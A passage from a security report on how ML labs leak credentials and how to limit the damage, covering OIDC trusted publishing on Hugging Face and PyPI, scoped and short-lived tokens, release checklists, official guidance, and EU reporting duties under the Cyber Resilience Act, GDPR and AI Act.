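This works only if the provider has a way to receive such reports. GitHub accepts up to 1,000 tokens per request and 60 requests an hour (*Revocation*), so all 349 GitHub tokens in the scan would fit in one request. But GitHub and Hugging Face tokens make up only about 0.5% of the secrets found, and reporting the rest depends on arrangements with many other companies. When El Yadmani and colleagues reported 50 leaks with unknown owners to the cloud storage providers, only Amazon replied, and it said that fixing them was the customer's responsibility.

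A provider that acts on reports automatically has to know who sent them. GitLab, a code-hosting service, signs its reports of leaked tokens, and its *Automatic response* explains that the provider checks the signature against GitLab's published keys before processing the tokens. GitLab's *Token Revocation API* requires companies that build their own revocation service to list the token types the service can revoke and to limit the number of requests. Repeated reports of a token must also have the same effect as one, since a scanner may find the same token in many datasets.

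Bulk reporting cannot help with every secret. If a lab runs its own database, no outside provider issued the password or can revoke it, so someone still has to find the lab and persuade it to change the password.

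## Replacing stored keys with short-lived, narrow access

A credential that expires after an hour stops working even if nobody finds the leak or gets the owner to act. Build jobs can get such credentials through workload identity federation, which issues them to programs that prove which job or machine they are. The speech lab could then publish its recogniser without keeping a hub token in GitHub's secret store.

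### How a build job proves its identity

The lab's build job follows a workflow, a file that lists the job's steps and the events that start it. Suppose the file is called `publish.yml`. Each release then involves four steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for a signed statement of its identity. The statement follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to other services.
2. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face and names the model repository it wants to change.
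3. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the statement with a rule that the lab has saved in that repository's settings.
4. If they match, Hugging Face returns a temporary token, and the job uses it to upload the model.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the values, called claims, that a statement can contain. These are the main ones for the lab.

| Claim | Value for the lab's job | Meaning |
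|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | GitHub's token service | Who signed the statement |
| `aud` (audience) | Hugging Face | Which service the statement is for |
| `repository` | speechlab/recogniser-training | Where the workflow is running |
| `ref` | refs/heads/main | The branch that started it |
| `workflow_ref` | The path to `publish.yml`, followed by the branch | Which workflow file is running |
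| `exp` (expiry) | Shortly after the job asked | When the statement stops being valid |

PyPI has used the same method since 2023. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, explains that PyPI reads the issuer's name from the statement, fetches that issuer's public keys and uses them to check the signature. It then checks the dates and the audience, and compares the repository, its owner and the workflow with the project's rule. A job may send statements to several services, and without the audience check, a dishonest service could forward the lab's statement to Hugging Face and receive a token for the lab's model.

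Nobody can forge a statement by copying the claims, because only the issuer has the private key. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out that the rule contains only public information, so a stranger who reads it gains nothing. LiteLLM's stolen publishing token was the kind of stored credential this method replaces. But the statement and the temporary token are still bearer credentials, and malicious code in the job can copy either one.

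### A strict rule and a loose one

The lab wants Hugging Face to accept only its release workflow, so it saves this rule:

```
provider:   GitHub Actions
repository: speechlab/recogniser-training
branch:     main
workflow:   publish.yml
```

Every value in the rule must match exactly. If the lab leaves out the branch, Hugging Face accepts a statement from any branch. If it also leaves out the workflow, any workflow in the repository can get a token. The table compares the three versions.

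| What asks for a token | Repository, branch and workflow | Repository and workflow | Repository only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `publish.yml` on main | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| `test.yml` on main | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| A counterfeit `publish.yml` on a new branch | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| `publish.yml` in a stranger's fork | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| `publish.yml` on main, after an intruder edits it | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

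The counterfeit works because anyone who can push to the repository can create a branch and add a file with the right name. The lab may require a second researcher to approve every change to main, but an intruder with one member's account can avoid that check by using another branch.

Attackers did this to Red Hat on 1 June 2026. They used an employee's GitHub account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. The workflow obtained publishing tokens from npm and released packages containing credential-stealing software. The protection on the main branch stayed in place, but npm accepted the uploads, so its rule evidently did not require releases to come from that branch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 altered packages, which together had about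 80,000 downloads a week.

Rules can also fail when they identify a repository by name, because the name may later belong to someone else. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports such a flaw, which affected packages with 10 million downloads. An attacker could exploit it through renamed GitHub repositories without stealing any credential, and GitHub, which runs npm, fixed it in early October, according to Spcnet.it's *npm Trusted Publishing sotto attacco* (2026).

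Larson recommended that services look up a permanent identification number for the owner when someone creates a rule, and check that number as well as the name. GitHub now includes permanent numbers for the owner and repository in the subject claim, which cloud providers commonly check. This applies by default to repositories created after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

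### Hugging Face's Trusted Publishers

Hugging Face introduced this method as Trusted Publishers on 8 June 2026, in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). It works with GitHub, GitLab and any other build system that issues OIDC statements. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the build system exchanges its OIDC statement for a token that can write to one repository and expires after 60 minutes. PyPI's equivalent tokens last at most 15 minutes.

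The hub attributes these uploads to a system user marked "[OIDC]" and records which issuer and job they came from. If the lab publishes only this way, an upload under a member's name is a warning sign.

A person can also set up a publisher on their own account. A build job then receives a read-only token for gated models, whose owners decide who may download them. The token cannot read the person's private repositories, so it exposes much less than an ordinary read token.

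Microsoft's storage link was public for about 1,069 days, from 20 July 2020 to 24 June 2023, counting its two successive tokens as one exposure. A Trusted Publisher token lasts one hour, so the link was public for about 25,700 times as long. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft's researchers, whose public download page needed a lasting link, but it is more informative for write tokens. Lasso and Truffle Security found hundreds of working write tokens in public files. If those tokens had lasted only one hour, almost all would have expired before either company looked.

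### What a short lifetime does not prevent

Malicious code that is already running in a release workflow can do its damage in less than an hour. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. Vulners' *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* reports that npm accepted them under TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing rule. TanStack wrote in its account of the attack, quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), that "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token". If a token expires while the workflow is still running, the code can request another.

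An intruder with a developer's account can also change the workflow itself. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case from 9 September in which someone used a maintainer's account to edit three lines of a release workflow so that any push to main would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow to publish without supervision. The malicious version stayed the package's latest release for nearly 36 minutes. Even the lab's strict rule would have accepted it, because the intruder had edited the right file on the right branch.

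PyPI's *Security model and considerations* therefore advises projects to protect a trusted publisher as carefully as an API token. It recommends a separate publishing job with as few steps as possible, and a GitHub environment, which is a named group of settings that can require chosen people to approve a job before it runs. The receiving service's rule should also name the environment, or an intruder could delete the line that mentions it from the workflow to avoid the approval step. Even required approval didn't stop the attacker in LiteLLM's October break-in, who had an owner's token and turned the approval rules off.

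npm has added a check outside the build system. A workflow can submit a version for review, and a maintainer then releases it after a two-step login, as GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) explains. Since 3 September 2026, new trusted-publishing rules have allowed this kind of submission by default, according to npm, and maintainers choose whether to permit direct publishing too. Hugging Face's documentation of Trusted Publishers describes no such step, so the lab would depend on approval within GitHub.

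Federation also does little good if the old key still works. When axios, a popular JavaScript library, was attacked in 2026, the project had set up trusted publishing but also kept a long-lived token. VentureBeat reports that npm gave the token precedence and did not require its removal. The attackers bypassed trusted publishing by using the token.

The rules need occasional review. PyPI attaches a publisher to a project, so removing a departing member does not remove the publishers they set up. On Hugging Face, anyone with the Write role on a repository can manage its publishers. After a break-in, the lab should check the list of publishers as well as revoke tokens, because an intruder may have added their own repository as a publisher.

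### Fine-grained tokens, service accounts and resource groups

Researchers still need stored tokens where no build system can verify their identity, such as on a laptop or in a notebook. Fine-grained tokens can limit the damage from a leak. For example, a researcher who only evaluates the recogniser could use a token that can read that one model but can't alter it or read the university's private repositories. However, someone has to update the token's permissions when the project adds a repository.

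A fine-grained token usually belongs to a person, and automation that relies on it can stop when that person leaves. Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced service accounts for Enterprise organisations on 12 June 2026. These accounts belong to the organisation and can only use fine-grained tokens. They don't take up paid seats, so an organisation can afford a separate one for each program. Their tokens can still leak and stay valid, so a build job should use a Trusted Publisher if it can.

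Resource groups restrict people as well as programs. An administrator puts related repositories in a group and adds the members who need them. Each repository can belong to only one group, and only the group's members can see its private repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, a member can have one of four roles in a group:

- Read, which gives access without the power to change anything.
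- Contributor, which lets a member create repositories and change only those.
- Write, which lets a member change, rename or delete any repository in the group.
- Admin, which adds control over the group's membership.

If each project has its own resource group, a stolen write token would be limited to the projects its owner works on. Resource groups require a Team or Enterprise plan, and Hugging Face says that in a free organisation "everyone has access to everything". But Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) lists member roles among the features available to all users, so a free organisation can at least limit some members to reading.

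In its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), Hugging Face said it planned to retire its broad read and write tokens once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older ones did. In August 2026, its documentation still listed all three types. It recommended using only fine-grained tokens in production but did not require this.

Hugging Face may have found that fine-grained tokens still lack something, or it may not want to break the many scripts that use the older read and write tokens. Retiring the older types would not end broad access, because fine-grained tokens have a "Full Access" preset. Administrators of organisations on a Team or Enterprise plan can already reject read and write tokens, or require approval for each fine-grained token, according to Hugging Face. By default, organisations accept all three types.

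### Training runs that outlast a token

If the lab's thirty-hour training job obtained a one-hour hub token at the start and uploaded each checkpoint with it, the uploads would fail after the first hour. Hugging Face does not let a program extend these tokens, so the job would have to exchange a new signed statement for a new token each time. It could not save the first statement for later, because statements expire too.

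The machine therefore needs a continuing way to prove its identity. GitHub provides one while a build job runs, but the machines it hosts stop a job after six hours. Some platforms for longer work issue their own identity statements. marimo's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a notebook platform that exchanges short-lived tokens for temporary credentials from AWS or CoreWeave, a company that rents out graphics processors. Notebooks can receive the credentials in environment variables or from a program that refreshes them. The second method suits long runs better because nobody can change a running program's environment variables from outside.

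Renewal weakens the protection somewhat, because malware on the lab's training machine could request new tokens for all thirty hours. In that case, the narrow scope of each token matters more than its lifetime.

The simplest solution is to separate training from publishing. The training job saves checkpoints to private storage, and a short build job publishes the final one. The hour starts when the job exchanges its statement for a token, so the build job should do this just before uploading. At 100 megabits per second, a 3-gigabyte recogniser takes about four minutes to upload. A 200-gigabyte model would take about four and a half hours, so a team publishing one would need a faster connection or would have to upload it in parts, with a new token for each.

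### The lab's redesigned release

The lab can now replace most of the credentials it started with. The costs below are rough estimates for a team of six.

| Change | Cost | Leak it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Put public files on the hub and keep private ones in Azure | A day of sorting files, and a second copy of some of them | A download link that also opens private data, as at Microsoft |
| Give each training run its own temporary links | A few minutes before each run, and a failed save if a link expires early | A storage key left in a notebook, configuration file or rented machine |
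| Publish through a Trusted Publisher | An afternoon of setup, and no more quick uploads from laptops | A hub write token left in a dataset, log or secret store |
| Send collaborators week-long links | New links every week | An account key forwarded in a chat message |
| Give the tracker and demonstration their own keys | Two more keys to keep track of | A personal key that opens another organisation's records |

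The lab moves the recogniser, its documentation and the recordings whose speakers agreed to publication into public repositories on the hub. Anyone can download these files without a login, but only the lab can change them. If the test file is among them, the reviewer no longer needs a signed link. Wiz recommended keeping shared files in a separate account, and the hub serves that purpose, although a researcher could still upload a consent form there by mistake.

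Suppose the company that rents out the machines does not issue identity statements. Before each training run, a researcher logs in to Azure and signs two links, one for reading the recordings and one for saving checkpoints in a new container. Both expire after 36 hours. Azure limits such links to seven days, so a three-week run would need at least three sets. The job reads its links from a file, so a researcher can replace them without restarting the job. Malware on the machine could copy the recordings and ruin that run's checkpoints, but it could not reach the consent forms, earlier models or the hub.

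The lab splits `publish.yml` into separate jobs for downloading the final checkpoint from Azure, testing the recogniser and uploading it. The download job gets temporary, read-only access to Azure through a rule like the one on the hub, and the upload job gets the hub token.

The lab gives the testing job no permission to request identity statements. GitHub lets any job with that permission request a statement addressed to any service, so a malicious package in the testing job could otherwise request one for Hugging Face. The hub would accept it, because the repository, branch and workflow would all match. The upload job takes its files directly from the download job and compares their hashes with those the lab recorded when training finished. A second researcher has to approve each release and any change to the main branch, which may delay an urgent correction if no one else is available.

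The two collaborating researchers abroad receive read-only links to the recordings, each valid for a week. If either forwards a link, anyone who receives it could copy the recordings until it expires. Microsoft's user-bound links would prevent this, but each researcher would need an Entra login. On the hub, both use their own accounts, with fine-grained tokens for this project's repositories.

**Remaining keys.** Some services don't support federation, so the lab still has to store keys for them. The lab replaces the personal tracker key with one from a team service account. The demonstration application also needs a stored key for the translation service, so the lab creates one just for that application and sets a low spending limit if the service allows it. With that limit, someone who steals the key could run up only a small bill, but could still stop the demonstration from working.

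After a successful test release, the lab deletes the old hub tokens, regenerates both Azure account keys and stops the account from accepting either key. It does this between training runs, because any program still using an old key will fail. Such a failure may help the lab find a copy of a key that nobody had listed.

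## Organisational rules, official guidance and law

The lab's new settings will protect it only as long as someone maintains them. A researcher in a hurry can create another broad token, and a warning can go to an inbox nobody reads. LiteLLM's October break-in began with a leaked key that the team had listed for revocation but never revoked.

### Who decides what

A small lab can assign the main decisions on one page.

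| Decision | The lab's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may create a credential | Any researcher, if it is read-only, covers one project and lasts up to a week. The data manager creates all others. |
| Who owns it | One named person, even if a program uses it |
| Who approves a public release | A researcher who did not prepare it |
| Who receives alerts | A shared address, with one person on duty each week and a deputy |
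| Who may revoke during an incident | The person on duty, without asking the owner first |

The last rule matters most on a weekend, when the owner may be travelling. It works only if the person on duty has the necessary permissions, so everyone who takes a duty shift should practise revoking a test token and regenerating a key on an empty storage account. The lab should also require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses an alert as a false alarm. That check might have caught Microsoft's mistake with its exposed storage link.

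The US standards agency NIST also advises assigning these roles. Its guide *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) gives high priority to defining security roles that cover model development, model operations and data science.

### A check before each release

Before publishing a model or dataset, the lab completes the following steps and keeps the evidence.

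| Step | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| List everything that will become public, including git history and image layers | The list, with a hash for each file |
| Search it all for secrets | The scanner's version, the commit it read and a decision on each finding |
| Open every link in the instructions from a browser with no login | The results, and confirmation that no link contains a signature |
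| Confirm that the lab may publish the data | The consent or licence for each group of recordings |
| Compare the model with the one that finished training | Matching hashes |
| Get approval from a second researcher | Their name and the exact commit they approved |
| Test the published copy | A download from outside the lab and, for an application, its log after one successful and one failed request |

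Suppose the scanner reports 14 strings in the recogniser's repository. Eleven are file hashes, two are tokens the lab has already revoked, and one looks like the password for a database on the university's private network. The scanner cannot test this last string, so the approver should treat it as live. The researcher therefore changes the password and then removes it from the files.

A dataset built from web pages or public code needs a different procedure, because the lab cannot revoke strangers' keys. The lab can replace each key with a placeholder and report the working ones to the companies that issued them.

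The lab will sometimes be unable to complete a step before a deadline. Its rule for exceptions could require a written request that names the skipped step and a date for completing it, and approval from someone other than the requester. No exception may allow the lab to publish a secret that works or that nobody could test. If the scan of the sample recordings is still running on the night before the conference, the lab can publish the model that evening and the recordings two days later.

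### How token policies enforce the rules

A hub or cloud provider can enforce some of these rules automatically. On Hugging Face, an organisation can block the broad read and write tokens. It can also require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token before it works, which gives the administrator a chance to question unnecessary permissions.

Hugging Face says the approval rule exempts tokens that administrators create. These tokens can do the most damage, as LiteLLM's October break-in showed. A lab can reduce this risk by having few administrators and asking them to use a separate, ordinary account for daily work.

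Expiry limits disable credentials that people forget to revoke. Azure can block storage links that exceed a maximum lifetime, but Hugging Face's token policies, as documented in November 2025, included no such limit. The lab would instead have to use the site's token list for administrators, which helps them find tokens that are unused or have not been replaced for a long time. The data manager could check the list on the first Monday of each month and revoke any token idle for 30 days.

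That list covers only tokens with access to the organisation on the hub. The lab needs its own inventory for everything else, with the owner, purpose, scope, storage location and expiry date of each credential. The lab has to record signed links when it creates them, because Azure keeps no list of them. The inventory must never contain the secrets themselves, because anyone who obtained it could then use the credentials it lists.

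Organisations can use audit logs to check whether people follow the rules. Hugging Face said in 2024 that its logs for Enterprise organisations recorded changes to repositories, settings and billing, along with the username, location, IP address and action for each change. An administrator could use them to spot a new member or an upload from an unfamiliar country. A log of changes may not reveal a thief who only downloads private files.

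### Departing staff, personal accounts and collaborators

Central controls work on accounts that an organisation manages. Single sign-on lets staff use one login for many services, so an administrator can block a departing employee's login in one place. However, some of the employee's access does not depend on that login.

| What the person leaves behind | Effect of removing their access | What the lab still has to do |
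|---|---|---|
| Personal hub token | It can no longer reach the lab's private repositories | Move any program that used it to a service account |
| Copy of a storage account key | None | Regenerate the key |
| Link signed with that key | None, unless a stored access policy controls it | Regenerate the key or change the policy |
| Link signed through their Entra login | It stops working once Azure refreshes its permissions | Replace it if anyone still needs it |
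| Trusted Publisher they set up | None | Review the repository's list of publishers |
| Training script in a personal repository | None | Revoke any credential it contains |

The lab should therefore go through its inventory on the person's last day. If it has already stopped using account keys, it can skip two of the harder tasks.

Personal accounts are harder to manage. A rule against copying work code to them would probably lead people to hide the practice, because they do it to work at home or keep a record of what they have built. The lab could instead ask researchers to list the public accounts they use for work and agree to have them scanned. It should not punish someone who reports their own leak within an hour, because it depends on hearing about leaks early.

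Outside collaborators may have no manager at the lab and may not read its alerts. The contractor who exposed CISA's keys, for example, did not respond to GitGuardian's warning. A written agreement can set an end date for each collaborator's access, name a contact at each institution and require each side to report a leak within, say, 24 hours. NIST similarly suggests that agreements document outside providers' security roles.

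### What official guidance recommends

The three best-known sets of recommendations cover different parts of the problem.

| Guidance | Credentials | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, July 2024 | Least privilege for training pipelines and model registries; continuous monitoring for secrets stored as plain text | Weights kept apart from training data; only indirect access to weights |
| NSA, CISA and partners, May 2025 | Access controls based on how sensitive the data is | Encryption, certified storage devices, signed revisions and secure deletion |
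| RAND, 2024 | Misconfigured access treated as a route for theft | Unmonitored extra copies of weights treated as a risk |

NIST's guide is the most useful for preventing leaked credentials. It advises organisations to monitor every development environment for plaintext secrets, which would include notebooks and build logs as well as code. It also suggests "multi-party authorization" for weights, where more than one person must approve access. NIST describes the document as a starting point, not a checklist, and it was still the final version in May 2026.

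Some of NIST's advice suits a company with secret models better than the speech lab. One example is "indirect access", which lets people use the weights through a controlled service without being able to copy the file. NIST also suggests considering whether to prevent all human access. The lab plans to give its weights to everyone, so it has little reason to keep them secret. It still needs to stop strangers from changing them, and NIST recommends monitoring the integrity of weights for both open and closed models.

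The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. The guidance recommends classifying data by sensitivity, encrypting it with AES-256 and recording changes in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. None of its ten general practices mentions access tokens or API keys.

That omission matters because encryption would not have protected the files behind Microsoft's exposed link. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk, but Azure decrypts stored files for anyone whose request it accepts, including a stranger with a valid link. A team could therefore follow the advice on encryption and certified storage and still expose its whole account. Classifying the data would have helped more if it had led someone to move the workstation backups out of an account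 used for public downloads.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the 2024 report on model weights for RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and sets out five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. It considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Its categories include unmonitored extra copies and incorrect settings that give unintended access, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A team could make either of these ordinary mistakes with one signed link.

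All three documents are advice, and a research team breaks no law merely by ignoring them. A contract can make them binding. NIST suggests that the buyer of an AI system agree with its suppliers on who carries out each practice, and the NSA advises data users to consider requiring formal certification from those who supply datasets and models. A contract can also require a lab to report a leak when no law does.

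### When a leak falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, published on EUR-Lex, regulates the security of software and hardware sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must report two kinds of event, and a leaked credential alone does not count as either.

An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw in the product that someone has used maliciously. A secret key built into a desktop application could be such a flaw if attackers used it to reach customers' data. A severe incident can instead affect how the manufacturer develops, produces or maintains the product. The law's own example is an attacker who puts malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates.

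A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, one online platform passes the reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

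A manufacturer's obligations are less clear when a publishing token was public for a day but nobody appears to have used it. An incident counts as severe if it is "capable of leading" to malicious code in the product, as a leaked publishing token is. But the leak must first qualify as an incident, which EU law defines as an event that compromised data or services. An event that could have done so but did not is a "near miss", and reporting it is voluntary. A manufacturer has a reasonable case for calling the leak a near miss if its logs show no use of the token, but a much weaker case if it has no logs.

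When researchers find and disclose a flaw in good faith, this does not trigger a duty to report it as an actively exploited vulnerability. The law also provides that a report does not in itself increase the liability of whoever makes it, which weakens one reason not to report.

**Free models and datasets.** Most academic releases probably fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 treats free open-source software as not placed on the market. The guidance makes exceptions where the supplier makes money from the software in other ways, such as by requiring users' personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. The lab's recogniser would therefore be exempt if the lab gives it away under an open licence and does not make money from it.

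The Act defines software as computer code, so a dataset of recordings is not software. Weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that do nothing without a program to run them. A company that sells a transcription application containing the lab's weights would have to consider the whole application, whether or not the weights alone count as software.

If a company offers both paid and free versions of its software, the Act treats it as an "open-source software steward" for the free version, which carries lighter duties. Stewards must still report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for developing the software. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 came after this duty began. It closely resembles the Act's example of a severe incident, because the attacker used the project's own release system. If LiteLLM's owner counts as a manufacturer or steward in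 the EU, it probably had to report the attack.

The Act covers software that users run themselves and the remote processing their product depends on, so hosted services are mostly outside it. Orrick notes that a manufacturer's build pipeline does not count as remote processing. An attack on the pipeline can still be a severe incident, because the Act covers harm to the production process separately.

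### Data protection and the AI Act

Data-protection law is more likely to apply to a research team. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The organisation that decides how the data is used must notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It must record every breach, including those it does not report.

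Suppose the lab is in the EU and its storage key appears in a public notebook for three days. The key gives access to voice recordings and signed consent forms, so strangers could identify the speakers. If detailed logs show that nobody outside the lab used the key, the lab can reasonably conclude that no outsider accessed the data. Without logs, it cannot rule out access and would struggle to argue that a risk to the speakers is unlikely. Storing logs may therefore cost less than notifying several hundred people.

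The duty to assess a breach belongs to the organisation responsible for the exposed data, which may not be the one that published the key. When a third party's database password appears in a training dataset, the database's owner has to assess the breach, but cannot do so until someone tells them about it.

The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, which European guidelines interpret as being reasonably certain that one has occurred. The organisation can take a short time to investigate an alert, but it can't safely postpone the deadline by ignoring its inbox. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance ties awareness under the Cyber Resilience Act to the same guidelines, so one written record of when the lab confirmed a leak can be used for both laws.

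EU data-protection and incident-reporting rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying them. The position includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the 72-hour rule remains in force.

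The EU AI Act imposes security duties on two groups. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have had to protect their models and the associated infrastructure and report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, will have similar duties later. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

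The Act defines a serious incident largely by its consequences, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A leaked token meets that definition only if it leads to such harm. The leak could still be evidence that a developer of a systemic-risk model had failed to secure the model. The speech lab's recogniser is in neither group.

| Event | Possible duty in the EU | Who has it |
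|---|---|---|
| A research lab's hub token leaks and logs show no use | Usually none, unless a contract requires notice | The lab |
| An attacker uses a token to publish malware in commercial software | Cyber Resilience Act: report a severe incident | Manufacturer, or in some cases the steward |
| Attackers exploit a key built into a product | Cyber Resilience Act: report an exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer |
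| A storage key exposes identifiable people's recordings | GDPR: assess, record and, unless risk is unlikely, notify | Organisation responsible for the recordings |
| A thief uses a credential to copy a systemic-risk model | AI Act: security duty, and a report if the incident is serious | Model's developer |

### Central control and quick sharing

Every approval delays someone. If each of the lab's six researchers needs two new credentials a month and loses half a day waiting for each, the lab loses six of its roughly 120 working days a month, or 5% of its research time. To avoid the wait, people will borrow a colleague's token, which makes the inventory unreliable and revocation harder. If the lab requires approval only for credentials that have write access or last more than a week, and these are two of the twelve requested, the loss falls to one day a month.

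Stricter control is justified when a theft would be irreversible. A company cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights the way it can revoke a stolen token. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting research ideas, recommends dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. It acknowledges that the higher security levels require "substantial restrictions on ordinary research practices". For a lab that publishes its methods and models, most of those restrictions would remove the benefit of its work and protect little.

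The evidence that organisational rules reduce leaks is weak. The large scans by GitGuardian, Wiz and Truffle Security counted exposed secrets but did not compare organisations that require token approval or release checks with similar ones that do not. In LiteLLM's October break-in, approval rules blocked one change but not the malicious release.

A large organisation could test a rule by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams and counting the live secrets in each group's repositories six months later. It would have to scan both groups the same way, including staff's personal accounts, because a strict rule could otherwise appear to work by moving leaks to places the scans don't cover.
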